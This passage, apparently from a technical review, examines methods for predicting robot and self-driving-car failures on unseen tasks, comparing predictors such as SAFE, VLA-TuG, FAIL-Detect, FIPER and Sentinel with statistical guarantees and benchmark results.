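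If half of the unknown failures in the repair example pass through familiar precursors, and the predictor catches 80% of those too, it detects 59% of failures after the repairs instead of 38%.

Precursors are also much easier to record than disasters. Liu and Feng put the disengagement rate of self-driving cars in California's 2021 report at about one per 50,000 miles. At that rate, there would be more than 1,800 disengagements in the distance human drivers travel per death. Liu and Feng argue that training data should include near misses as well as crashes, because a controller has to learn from the dangers it avoided.

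Perception errors are more frequent still, and a robot can label many of them itself. Rabiee and Biswas note that earlier failure predictors needed enough labelled failures before deployment, whereas theirs keeps learning where the robot is deployed. The robot therefore starts adding a new building to the record on its first drive through it. The predictor may be unreliable there for an hour or a week rather than permanently, as long as the first errors do no serious damage.

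A record of past failures can help predict new ones only if the new ones produce a precursor. Kuhn noted that motion data may contain none if the software doesn't react to its surroundings. For example, a car whose detector mistakes an overturned white lorry for open road may drive smoothly until the collision. Koopman considers this a general weakness, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in rare cases, and thinks that getting a car to request help when it needs it is far from solved.

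The precursor must also have the same relationship to failure in the new conditions. Suppose that in one city a car hesitates before 80% of its failures and in 10% of normal stretches of driving. In another city with crowded crossings, it hesitates before 80% of failures but also in half of the normal stretches, where waiting is correct. An alarm based on hesitation would still detect 80% of failures, but its false-alarm rate would rise from 10% to 50%. The detection rate can also fall. If engineers train the controller to move more smoothly, it may stop hesitating before failures without failing any less often.

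Finally, small errors have to share causes with the disasters, as they do when a robot's own shadow spoils its map. A car will not learn to recognise a collapsed bridge from scraping kerbs, however often it does so. The reply is therefore strong for failures that grow out of common weaknesses, but weak for those that arise suddenly from something the system has never had trouble with. Only tests on unseen tasks can show how many failures belong to each group.

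### What a mathematical guarantee covers

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) describes how to train failure predictors that have a proven limit on their errors in environments they have not seen. Whether this answers the argument from coverage depends on what "not seen" means.

An environment here is everything outside the robot, such as the arrangement of obstacles around a drone. An error is a failed run without an alarm before the failure, or a successful run with one. The guarantee uses a result from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that limits how much worse a learned model can do on new data than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

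expected error ≤ training error + √[ (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ].

N is the number of training environments. KL measures how far training has moved the predictor from a starting version, which must be chosen without using those N environments. Strictly, both versions are probability distributions over many predictors. A predictor that changes a lot to fit its examples may have memorised them, so it gets a weaker guarantee. With 10,000 environments and δ = 1%, the square-root term adds at least 2.2 percentage points.

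The researchers tested the method on a drone that crashed in 25.3% of simulated environments. They used 10,000 environments to prepare a starting version of the predictor and another 10,000 to train it and calculate a guaranteed limit on its error. That limit was 12.8%, and the measured error in new simulated environments was 10.1%. In a harder setting with obstacles hidden behind other obstacles, the limit was 15.4% and the measured error was 12.5%. In 30 real flights, 15 in each setting, the predictor raised three false alarms and missed no crashes.

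This guarantee is stronger than that of a conformal threshold. The method can limit missed failures as well as false alarms. Its guarantee also holds with high probability for the engineer's particular training set, whereas the usual conformal guarantee is an average over possible training sets. In a small example, Farid and colleagues show that many individual conformal predictors exceed the guaranteed error rate even though the average stays below it.

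But every new environment must come from the same distribution as the training environments. The guarantee covers new arrangements of the same kinds of obstacle, but not conditions such as fog, glass walls or a forest, which Farid and colleagues leave to future work. Strictly, it doesn't cover the real flights either, because the training environments were simulated. In one of the tests on a real robot arm, the predictor was wrong in 4 of 30 attempts, or 13.3%, slightly above the limit of 13.0%. The researchers mention differences between simulated and real camera images as a possible reason, although a gap this small could easily be chance.

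Rare failures weaken the guarantee even when conditions stay the same. Farid and colleagues give an example in which at least 87.5% of runs succeed and the predictor with the fewest errors never raises an alarm. They therefore also derive limits that weight missed failures and false alarms separately. These limits contain the extra term

(5/3) · √[ (1 − p) · ln(2/δ) / (N·p) ],

where p is a cautious estimate of the share of the rarer outcome, normally failure. With N = 10,000, δ = 1% and p = 25%, the term is about 0.07. With p = 0.1%, it is about 1.2, and a limit above 1 on an error rate says nothing. Reducing it to 0.07 again would take more than 3 million environments. Farid and colleagues acknowledge this problem for policies that succeed 99.9% of the time.

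A partial change in conditions is easier to handle, at least on paper. If a share ε of the new environments comes from outside the old distribution, and the predictor may be wrong in all of those, then

expected error ≤ (1 − ε) · old limit + ε.

If 10% of the environments were unfamiliar, the drone's limit would rise from 12.8% to 21.5%. This fraction, ε, has to come from knowledge of where the drone will fly next, because the old record contains no information about it.

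## How well do trained predictors do on tasks they have not seen?

To find out how often new failures come with familiar warning signs, researchers usually keep a few tasks out of the training data and then test the predictor on them. In the published tests of SAFE and ActProbe, average AUROCs fell by 2 to 12 points on these held-out tasks. But the tests treat every held-out task as equally new, and most count an alarm as correct even if it comes after the mistake.

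*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* avoids both problems in its tests of its predictor, VLA-TuG. It distinguishes three degrees of novelty and counts only alarms that come at or before the onset of failure.

### Three degrees of novelty

The main tests use the robot policy GR00T and 218 simulated tabletop tasks from the LIBERO-X collection. GR00T attempted each task about ten times and failed in 1,258 of 2,180 runs.

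The easiest test held out 43 individual tasks, though the training data could still include very similar ones, such as putting another bowl on the same shelf. For a harder test, the researchers described each task by its skill, kind of object, spatial relation, landmark and length, and held out all 56 tasks with certain combinations of these. The predictor was then trained on each element but not on those combinations. The hardest test held out an entire skill, such as pushing buttons or stacking objects. The researchers repeated it for each of the eight skills.

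To judge whether an alarm was early, the researchers needed to know when each failure began. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model that can analyse video, marked when the mistake that caused the failure became apparent or, if there was no single mistake, when a person would have taken over. The labelling cost about one cent per failed run. The researchers released the labels for all 3,180 simulated runs, 1,000 of which come from an older and smaller set of tasks.

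The measure is the average early-detection rate over a range of alarm thresholds:

A = (1/0.4) ∫ D(f) df, with f from 0 to 0.4.

D(f) is the share of failures for which the predictor raises an alarm at or before the onset, with the threshold set to give a false-alarm rate of f. The range of f stops at 40% because a monitor that interrupted more than 40% of successful runs would be impractical. If a predictor raised alarms equally often in failed and successful runs, and always in time, D(f) would equal f and A would be 20%. A predictor that guesses scores lower because some of its alarms in failed runs come after the onset.

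### Training only on the moments before the mistake

Like *SAFE*'s recurrent version, VLA-TuG uses an LSTM to process the robot policy's internal features. The main difference is in the labels. *SAFE* labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, while VLA-TuG uses

y_t = 1 up to the failure onset, and no label after it.

Every moment of a successful run gets the label 0. If a robot drops a cup at step 60 of a 220-step run, VLA-TuG trains on the first 60 steps and leaves out the other 160. Labelling those 160 as normal would be wrong because the run has already failed by then.

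The argument for this is that the aftermath of a failure is easy to recognise but of little use for predicting what comes next. A network can learn that a cup lying on its side means failure without learning what happens before a cup falls. A fallen cup also does not help it predict that a robot will miss a button. An arm approaching its target at the wrong angle might precede both failures, so a predictor that has learned this sign has a better chance on an unfamiliar task.

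The table compares VLA-TuG with *SAFE*'s recurrent version and with a distance measure like the one in the *SAFE* tests. The distance measure is based on how far the policy's features are from those of past successes and past failures. "Seen" means new runs of training tasks.

| What the researchers held out | VLA-TuG, seen | VLA-TuG, unseen | SAFE, seen | SAFE, unseen | Distance, seen | Distance, unseen |
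|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks | 67.9% | 40.2% | 64.6% | 40.4% | 69.6% | 30.6% |
| Combinations | 67.0% | 47.0% | 64.7% | 41.2% | 64.4% | 22.3% |
| A whole skill | 67.8% | 39.0% | 62.5% | 30.1% | 71.2% | 15.9% |
| A task on a real robot | 47.6% | 25.8% | 44.5% | 25.1% | 43.0% | 19.6% |

All three methods lose a large part of their early warnings on unseen tasks. The distance measure was the best method tested on seen skills but fell below 20% on unseen ones. This drop makes sense because the features of an unfamiliar skill may be far from both past successes and past failures, so the difference between the two distances means little.

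Averaged over the thresholds, VLA-TuG warned in time of 39.0% of failures on unseen skills while interrupting 20% of successful runs. This is clearly better than guessing, but still weak.

VLA-TuG did better on new combinations than on new tasks, although new combinations should be harder, so scores do not fall steadily as tasks become more novel. Each test used a single fixed set of held-out tasks, and the set of new combinations may have been easier to judge.

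On the real robot, the researchers held out one of eight tasks at a time. VLA-TuG led *SAFE* by less than a point, and results varied widely between tasks. Moving every failure onset one second later put *SAFE* slightly ahead. On LIBERO-X, moving the onsets by up to two seconds didn't change VLA-TuG's rank. VLA-TuG may still have a small advantage on that benchmark, because it is both trained and graded on Gemini's onsets, while *SAFE* is trained only on the outcomes of runs.

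ActProbe performed almost as well on unseen tasks as on seen ones in its developers' own tests, but here it scored 13.6% on unseen skills and only 20.3% on seen ones. Its score had little room to fall on unseen skills because it rarely warned before failure onset even on seen ones.

### Do these labels help with new tasks in particular?

The researchers also trained VLA-TuG's network with other labels. On unseen skills, it scored 39.0% with its usual labels and 21.6% when they labelled every moment of a failed run as a failure. Labelling only a short window before the onset gave 25.5%, and labelling that window plus everything after the onset gave 17.0%.

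The usual labels helped about as much on seen skills, where they scored 67.8% against 52.1% for whole-run labels. In the mildest test, they led whole-run labels by 18 points on seen tasks but only 2 on unseen ones. Training on the moments before the onset therefore produces earlier warnings on LIBERO-X, but there is less evidence that it helps a predictor generalize better. On the older set of tasks, the usual labels clearly led only on seen tasks with GR00T, one of the two policies tested there.

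Part of the gap between seen and unseen tasks may come from the predictor recognising the task. VLA-TuG's labels mark a failed run as a failure from its first step. If GR00T failed in nine of its ten attempts at a task, a predictor could learn to predict failure as soon as it recognises that task, and this would count as early detection. It would have no such record for an unseen task. The same shortcut could explain why a simple distance measure did so well on seen skills. Testing a predictor that is given only the task's identity would help check this.

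### Limits on missed failures as well as false alarms

A conformal threshold limits only false alarms. VLA-TuG also limits missed failures, using an existing statistical method called Learn-then-Test. The engineer sets a maximum false-alarm rate, α, and a minimum early-detection rate, β. The method then tests 181 thresholds on runs not used for training. It accepts a threshold only if the results would be very unlikely for a threshold that missed either target. If no threshold passes, the method abstains because it cannot show that the predictor meets the targets.

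A threshold passes the test only if its measured false-alarm rate is well below α. Suppose α is 20% and there are 80 successful test runs. A threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would raise about 16 false alarms, but a threshold can raise at most 6 and still pass, because the method has to allow for chance and for having tried many thresholds. With at least 90% confidence, every accepted threshold meets both targets on new runs of the same kind.

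The researchers tried this in 14 trials across the three LIBERO-X tests. For each false-alarm limit, the table shows the highest early-detection target that the method could certify in at least half of the trials. The last column is for the simplest kind of conformal threshold, which never abstains.

| False-alarm limit | Early-detection target | Trials certified | Limit held on unseen tasks | Detection target held on unseen tasks | Limit held on unseen tasks, conformal |
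|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 14% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 0% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 0% |

On seen tasks, both targets held in every certified trial. No trial could certify a false-alarm limit of 10% together with any of the detection targets. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of certified trials, compared with at most 21% for the simplest conformal threshold. (*SAFE*'s time-varying conformal threshold reached 29% at the 15% limit, although the paper's abstract gives 21% as the maximum for both.)

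The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, much of which comes from its safety margin. With a false-alarm limit of 20%, its actual rate was 10.4% on seen tasks and 15.5% on unseen ones. A conformal threshold with a limit of 10% had almost the same rates, 9.3% and 15.6%. On the unseen tasks, it caught 35% of failures early, compared with 37% for the new method. An engineer who expects conditions to change could therefore get a similar result by setting a stricter conformal limit. The new method does add a detection target and the option to abstain.

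The percentages for unseen tasks are also rough. Seven certified trials are few, and some of the trials share the same unseen tasks.

These guarantees all require new runs to be exchangeable with the old ones, so none covers an unseen task. Suppose a tipped-over container means failure in every known task, and the new task is to empty a box by tipping it over. The false-alarm rate on the new task could be close to 100% even though the guarantee still holds for the tasks it covers.

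More runs of the known tasks would not solve this, because a guarantee about new skills would have to treat each skill as one example, and there are only eight. If a ninth skill were drawn at random from the same source, the chance that its false-alarm rate was higher than all the others would be at most one in nine. That bound may not hold in practice, because people do not choose new jobs for a robot at random.

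### When more than the task changes

An unseen task in a simulator still has the same robot, cameras and physics. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested *SAFE*'s approach on a real robot arm under larger changes, including new objects, new tasks, clutter, and different lighting and starting positions.

With the policy π0, the *SAFE* predictor had an F1 score of 0.41, averaged over nine alarm thresholds, while raising the alarm in every run would have scored 0.73. With π0-FAST, the predictor scored 0.75, and constant alarms would have scored 0.77. Constant alarms score well because around 60% of the runs failed, but they would be useless in practice. Still, a score of 0.41 suggests that the predictor missed most of the failures.

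When Rajaprakash and colleagues added runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data, the scores rose to 0.54 and 0.81. With π0, a predictor that always raised an alarm would still have scored higher.

### New roads

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran a milder test on driving software. In *SRP*, they trained failure predictors for three driving policies in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each predictor uses the policy's internal description of other road users, the car itself and the map. It gives every element a risk score and combines the scores so that one dangerous vehicle can stand out among many harmless ones. The label is 1 if the car collides, runs a red light or stop sign, or leaves its route within two seconds.

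The researchers then tested the predictors, without retraining, on 220 new routes and on 20 routes from CARLA's public driving competition. The table gives the AUROC.

| Driving policy | Original test routes | 220 new routes | 20 competition routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 83.3% | 80.7% | 76.9% |
| UniAD | 86.8% | 86.4% | 82.9% |
| VAD | 85.3% | 92.3% | 87.8% |

These predictors and their alarm thresholds also worked well on new routes. With thresholds from the original routes, the predictors raised false alarms in 2.7% to 6.4% of moments with no failure ahead and warned of 50% to 72% of failures. The lower detection rates come from the competition routes, where the results are consistent with only 17 to 19 failures per policy.

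For the failures that the predictors caught, the reported averages work out to about 1.5 to 1.8 seconds of warning. Drivers typically need longer than that to take over, but an automatic emergency response could still use the warning.

A new route in the same simulator is a small change. The original routes already covered several towns and kinds of weather, and Liang and colleagues did not hold any of these out for testing. The new routes could therefore contain new arrangements of familiar traffic in familiar weather, much like the mildest VLA-TuG tests.

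The object-detection work by Rahman and colleagues is a harder test of new surroundings. Their predictor kept an AUROC of 86% to 93% on a held-out dataset. In the same tests, a simpler predictor that used only the detector's last layer reached 56% to 75%, although it had the same ten-frame window and was trained on the same roads. The way the main predictor combines all the detector's layers therefore seems to contribute to its performance on the held-out dataset.

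Changing the dataset changes many things at once, so if a predictor does badly on a new one, the cause may be the new camera, city or weather. *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains* (2021) describes forecasts of a pedestrian detector's average performance on two unseen datasets, one of them recorded in 50 cities. The researchers expected the forecasts to be off by a constant amount, partly because the cameras and their positions were different.

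Paired tests could separate these causes. *Fail2Drive* (2026) provides 100 pairs of simulated routes. One route in each pair is familiar, and the other contains a change such as an unfamiliar obstacle or a parked car at an odd angle. The benchmark measures how well driving policies handle these changes, but researchers could use the same pairs to measure how much worse a failure predictor performs because of one particular change.

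### New kinds of failure

A robot can miss its grasp whether it is stacking cups or opening a drawer, so testing a predictor on a held-out task or skill does not necessarily test it on a new failure mode.

The clearest test of the difference comes from outside robotics. In *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability*, Dória and Campos (2026) used recordings of 371 measurements per second, such as memory use and disk activity, from Linux computers with deliberately inserted programming errors. The predictor learned from 42 failures under a workload that mostly kept the processor busy. The five failure modes were crashes, hangs, and problems with the processor, the memory or the kernel, which is the core of the operating system.

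For each mode, the researchers selected the measurements that best indicated it. The failure score at each moment is

S = max over modes m of Σ w_{f,m} |z_f| / W_m.

Here z_f is the distance of measurement f from its healthy average, in standard deviations. The weight w_{f,m} reflects how important the measurement is for mode m, and W_m is the sum of the weights for that mode. An alarm sounds when S stays above the threshold for five seconds, and the mode with the highest value is the first candidate for the cause.

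The researchers then tested the predictor on two new workloads, one that mostly used the disk and one that mostly used memory.

| Workload | Failures detected | Correct failure mode, among detected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Processor (training) | 95% | 100% |
| Disk (new) | 91% | 34% |
| Memory (new) | 94% | 47% |

The predictor detected failures almost as well on workloads it had not seen, with a false-alarm rate below 1%, but it often misidentified the failure mode. Under the disk workload, for example, it attributed many kernel and processor failures to memory problems. The predictor can detect a failure just by noticing that many measurements are far from normal, but to name the mode it has to recognise a particular pattern, which changes with the workload.

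Dória and Campos got the detection result without retraining the predictor, but they used healthy recordings from each new workload to define what was normal and to reset the alarm threshold. For a robot, the equivalent would be to watch some successful runs of the new task first. The training data also included all five failure modes, so the new workloads tested the predictor on familiar kinds of failure under new conditions.

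In a separate test, the researchers left one failure mode at a time out of training and had the classifier label failures of that mode. It got 0 of 42 right, which was inevitable because a classifier cannot give a label it has never learned. Its mistakes followed a pattern, however. It labeled all of the hangs as memory failures, 88% of the memory failures as kernel failures, and 82% of the processor failures as crashes. An operator who trusted the label might therefore apply the wrong repair. The test covered only labeling, so it doesn't show how many failures of an unseen mode would have triggered an alarm.

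VLA-TuG also tries to name the failure mode, and it is less accurate on unseen skills. Its first guess was right 20% of the time on those skills, averaged over the modes, compared with 34% on seen skills and 14% for always guessing the most common mode. On unseen tasks with the real robot, it did barely better than that fixed guess.

A monitor can miss failures that happen at an unfamiliar stage of a task, even when the task, objects and robot are all familiar. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* tested a monitor on a real robot that had to stack two cups inside a third. The monitor caught every attempt that failed on the second cup and none that failed on the first. The researchers explain that the attempts that failed on the first cup stopped before reaching any state the monitor had learned. The experiment included very few attempts, so it illustrates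 the problem but does not establish how often it occurs.

None of the driving tests described here holds out a type of weather or a failure mode, and the robot tests mostly hold out tasks. The results probably overstate how well the predictors would work in conditions that nobody foresaw. Benchmark designers choose the held-out skill from their own list and keep the robot, camera and simulator the same, whereas several things can change at once in an unforeseen situation. Some unforeseen failures will be easy to detect because they disturb everything at once, but tests on tidy, familiar scenes cannot show what share of failures this applies to.

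The labels released with VLA-TuG would allow a harder test. In 37% of the failed LIBERO-X runs, the robot went for the wrong object. Researchers could train the predictor on the other failures, then count how many of these it catches before the failure begins.

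## What can stand in for failures that have not happened yet?

Engineers who have no recordings of a failure can train a model on successful runs, which are easy to collect, and use it to flag whatever looks different. They can also train on failures they cause deliberately, in a simulator or on real robots.

### Learning only from success

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* uses the task of putting a square on a peg to illustrate the case for training failure detectors on successful runs. A single trained robot policy failed at the task in at least six ways. The square slipped out of the gripper early or late, came to rest at various wrong angles, or never left the table. Nobody can list and record every such failure, so the paper's detector, FAIL-Detect, trains only on successes.

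FAIL-Detect turns the robot's latest observations (image features and the state of the arm) into a single failure score. The most consistent of the scores they tried uses a flow network. This network learns to shift observations from successful demonstrations, in small steps, until together they look like standard random noise, in which every number is an independent draw from a bell curve around zero. During a run, the network shifts the current observation in the same way. The result is a list of numbers Z_t, and the failure score is the sum of their squares:

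s_t = ‖Z_t‖²

The probability density of standard noise is proportional to exp(−s_t/2), so a high score means that Z_t is improbable. If Z_t contains 100 numbers, familiar observations should score about 100 and rarely more than 140. A score of 200 would suggest that the successful runs contained nothing similar. But training does not guarantee that unfamiliar observations will score high, because the network has never learned where to shift them. A detector that learns only from successful runs therefore also relies on an assumption about inputs outside its training data.

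Normal scores rise and fall with the stages of a task, so FAIL-Detect, like *SAFE*, uses a conformal threshold that varies over the run.

The researchers tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. To create new conditions, they raised the simulated camera 10 centimetres partway through a run. They gave the real robot a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, or a green towel when it had trained only with white and grey ones.

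The average best balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. "Best" seems to mean that the best-performing score was picked in each setting, so an engineer who has to choose one score beforehand should expect lower accuracy. The alarms often coincided with a visible mishap, such as a hammer slipping as one arm passed it to the other, so they were detections more than predictions. But the flow score took only about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for a method that samples 256 alternative plans.

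The main weakness appeared when conditions changed. In simulation, thresholds from familiar runs still worked after the camera had moved. On the real robot, they made most scores less accurate, and some methods raised an alarm on nearly every run, including the successful ones. Thresholds from successful runs in the new condition worked better, but an engineer can set these only after the robot has succeeded there several times. The researchers add that many successes in the new conditions were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. That is debatable, because a robot that folds a towel slowly has still completed the task.

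### When novelty is harmless

Novelty has been an unreliable sign of error. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that recorded which neurons in a late layer of a traffic-sign classifier were on or off for each stop sign the classifier got right in training. The monitor then flagged any image that produced a new pattern. With exact matching, it flagged 33% of the validation images, and only 10% of those were errors. When it also accepted patterns that differed from a recorded one in up to three neurons, it flagged 4.6% of the images, and 55% of those were errors.

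These percentages are consistent with a test of 240 images. Exact matching would have flagged 79 of them, including 8 errors, and loose matching would have flagged 11, including 6 errors. Loosening the match thus removed 66 false alarms but missed two more errors, and almost half of the remaining warnings were still false.

Novelty detectors can also raise false alarms on robots. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes a simulated task in which two robots close a box. When the box's size and shape changed, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three novelty detectors that compared image features with those of past successes flagged every one of these successful runs.

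This is a serious objection for general-purpose robots, which constantly meet new objects and instructions. Suppose a household robot has put apples and oranges into a bowl, and someone asks it to do the same with a mango. The robot will probably succeed even though the mango is unfamiliar. A detector that sounds an alarm at every new fruit doesn't help predict which ones the robot will drop. Collecting successful runs with each new object would solve this only for objects the robot has already handled, and failure data has the same limitation.

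Most replies to this objection add evidence from the robot's behaviour. If the policy can handle the mango, its plans should be similar to those it makes for an orange.

### Requiring two warning signs

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with FIPER, which raises an alarm only if both the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's plans are uncertain.

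FIPER measures unfamiliarity with two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns the policy's image features into a list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers on successful runs. Its error is small for familiar images and large for unfamiliar ones, so the error serves as a novelty score.

To measure uncertainty, FIPER asks the policy for many alternative plans from the same observation. Simply measuring how far apart they are would be misleading. If half of the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, they differ a lot, yet both options are sound. FIPER therefore sorts the planned positions into bins and computes the entropy

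H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of plans in bin i. Two equally full bins have an entropy of 0.69, however far apart they are. Plans scattered evenly over ten bins have an entropy of 2.30. So the entropy stays low when the policy has a few clear options and rises when its plans are all over the place.

FIPER adds up each score over a short recent period, because robots often recover from a moment of novelty or hesitation. In tests on five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair, its balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 67% for novelty alone, 74% for entropy alone, and 69% for FAIL-Detect's flow score. The gain from combining novelty and entropy varied by task. FIPER scored 96% on the chair task, where novelty and entropy each scored 80% alone, but it did no better than entropy alone on block stacking and PushT.

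The gain comes from raising fewer false alarms. The table compares FIPER with a version that raises an alarm when either score is too high, under three ways of setting the thresholds.

| Threshold | Both scores high: failures caught | Both: false alarms | Either score high: failures caught | Either: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, varying over the run | 72% | 16% | 98% | 82% |
| Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 93% | 57% |
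| Varying, without a guarantee | 91% | 35% | 100% | 95% |

Römer and colleagues used the last row for their main results. It catches the most failures, but it interrupts a third of successful runs, and the mathematical limit on false alarms does not apply to it. They also chose the type of threshold and the length of the recent period that worked best across the same five tasks, so the results somewhat overstate the method's performance. As Li and colleagues found with their clock, part of FIPER's accuracy disappears when the runs being compared have lasted equally long.

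FIPER's rule misses failures in which a policy confidently does the wrong thing. The policy's entropy is low in these cases, so the rule raises no alarm, however unusual the scene is.

### Erratic robots and stuck robots

Sentinel, an earlier monitor from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), can also catch a policy that is confidently doing the wrong thing. It uses one detector for erratic behaviour and another for lack of progress.

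For erratic behaviour, Sentinel compares successive plans. A policy may plan to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but it should not keep switching between them. Because a single plan is partly random, Sentinel samples a whole batch at each planning step and measures how much the two batches differ where they cover the same moments. The failure score is the running total

η_t = D(P_0, P_1) + D(P_1, P_2) + … + D(P_{t−1}, P_t)

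where P_i is the batch of plans at step i, and D is a statistical distance between the overlapping parts of two batches.

A robot that stands still, or that smoothly puts an object in the wrong place, has consistent plans and therefore a low score. For such cases, Sentinel sends a video of the run so far to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The prompt includes a description of the task and the question of whether the robot is still making progress. Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector reports a failure.

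*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports that, with the altered boxes, comparing plans caught 99% of failures and flagged only 7% of successes, while the image-based novelty detectors had flagged every success. In the paper's tests where most robots failed by getting stuck or drifting off, the comparison caught only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% but also raised the false-alarm rate by seven percentage points. With a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

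The vision-language model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer, and in the box task its alarms came after about 21 seconds. The researchers accept this delay because a stuck robot is rarely an emergency. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better. The model's accuracy is harder to interpret because the prompt also included the elapsed time and the time limit. As with ActProbe, some of that accuracy may come from knowing how long the task had been running.

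The two signals in *VLA-FAIL*, plan agreement and the distance of the policy's features from its training data, take less computation. To measure agreement, the method compares only plans the policy has already produced, so it needs no extra samples. It divides the difference between them by the robot's speed, since a one-centimetre mismatch matters more when the robot is inserting a peg than when it is sweeping across a table. Together the two signals added 1 to 3 milliseconds to planning times of 77 and 136 milliseconds.

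In tests of two policies on six real tasks, combining the plan consistency and distance signals, as VLA-FAIL does, did not clearly work better than using one alone. The tests measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if most alarms are right even at thresholds that catch most failures. On average, plan consistency alone scored 0.89, distance alone 0.82 and the two together 0.86. Across the twelve pairings of policy and task, VLA-FAIL beat both signals in three, tied with the better one in two and did worse than it in seven. The argument for combining them is speed, because the distance signal often rises before the robot starts to behave erratically. In simulated tests with a policy called X-VLA, adding the distance signal improved a measure of alarm time from 0.27 to 0.18 (lower is better).

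A method's performance also depends heavily on the policy. On the same set of simulated tasks, Sentinel's comparison of plan batches ranked first of six methods with X-VLA and last with π0.5. An engineer could not have predicted this from the earlier tests.

None of these signals responds when both plans and features look normal. VLA-FAIL gives two examples, a robot that confidently stops and one that ignores its instructions.

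### Disturbing the policy to see whether it wavers

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, look for uncertainty in the policy itself. Their idea is that training data constrain a policy's behaviour tightly in familiar situations and loosely elsewhere. If so, small random changes to the policy's weights should barely affect its plans in familiar situations but make them diverge in unfamiliar ones.

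They make four altered copies of the policy. In each copy, they change selected weight matrices from W to

W + (σ/√n) · A·Bᵀ

where A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers, n is the number of inputs to the layer, and σ sets the strength of the change. The narrow matrices keep the copies cheap to store. At each planning step, the original and the copies plan from the same image and the same random starting point, so any disagreement comes from the weights. The failure score is the variance of their planned movements, averaged over the last few planning steps. Only the original controls the robot.

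The main tests used π0.5 in 6,000 simulated runs with changed object positions, surroundings or object appearance. The method's AUROC averaged 86.6% over twelve sets of tasks. Entropy scored 84.3%, disagreement among ordinary samples from the unaltered policy 81.4%, and the two novelty detectors 73.6% and 62.5%. The novelty detectors were also inconsistent. The one that FIPER uses ranged from 54% to 97%, which fits the view that unfamiliar scenes lead to failure in some settings but not others.

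The AUROC of Lee and Har's method also varied, from 64% to 96%. The lowest result came from tasks in which objects had moved and the policy succeeded only 21% of the time. All these AUROCs use the highest score in each run, so they were probably raised by failed runs being longer. With thresholds set from familiar successful runs, the method's balanced accuracy was 76%, and its alarms came on average a little over halfway through a failed run.

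On a real robot, a plain novelty detector did better than the new method. The policy had learned to put a green cup in a box, and the researchers swapped in a black cup. Over 50 attempts, the novelty detector's AUROC was 94.8% and the new method's was 86.2%. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure are more closely linked when a robot has only one task. That seems right, and it limits what we can learn about success-only detectors from single-task tests, which researchers used to evaluate both FAIL-Detect and FIPER.

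Although the method needs no training, Lee and Har used 20 successful and 10 failed attempts with the green cup to choose σ for the real robot. The AUROC was 75% at σ = 0.1 but 40%, worse than chance, at σ = 0.3. In simulation, the best σ was 0.6. An engineer with no failed runs would have had little basis for choosing σ for the real robot.

### Making failures on purpose

A simulator can produce failures in bulk without breaking anything. Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, began with successful simulated runs and spoiled them systematically. They first reviewed existing robot recordings and drew up a list of seven failure modes:

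- the gripper never closes
- the object slips out
- the hand goes to the wrong position
- the hand turns by the wrong angle
- the hand does not turn at all
- the robot does the steps in the wrong order
- the robot handles the wrong object

A program then went through the key moments of each task and inserted each failure mode wherever it could make the task fail. To produce a slip, for example, it opened the gripper shortly after the grasp. To produce a wrong order, it had the robot carry a cube to a drawer before opening the drawer. The simulator's test for success helped identify the changes that made the task fail. Because the program had made the changes itself, it could also write the label and a short explanation.

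This gave 49,000 examples from 79 tasks. Duan and colleagues used them to train a vision-language model that judges each step of a task from pictures and explains what went wrong. On three datasets outside its training data, the model beat the next-best model, a version of GPT-4o with worked examples in its prompt, by 10.3%. The test included real robots, so the model learned something about real failures from simulated ones. But the researchers produced at least one of the datasets with the same failure generator in a different simulator, so some of the test failures came from the same list as the training failures.

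The method can only produce failures on that list. A bag that tears or a drawer that jams is not on it, and many simulators could not represent a torn bag anyway. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) identify the narrow coverage of failure data as a severe obstacle to generalisation. They extended the approach to recordings of real robots and produced 36,000 examples, again by altering successful runs. Another problem is that simulated images look different from real ones, as *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) points out.

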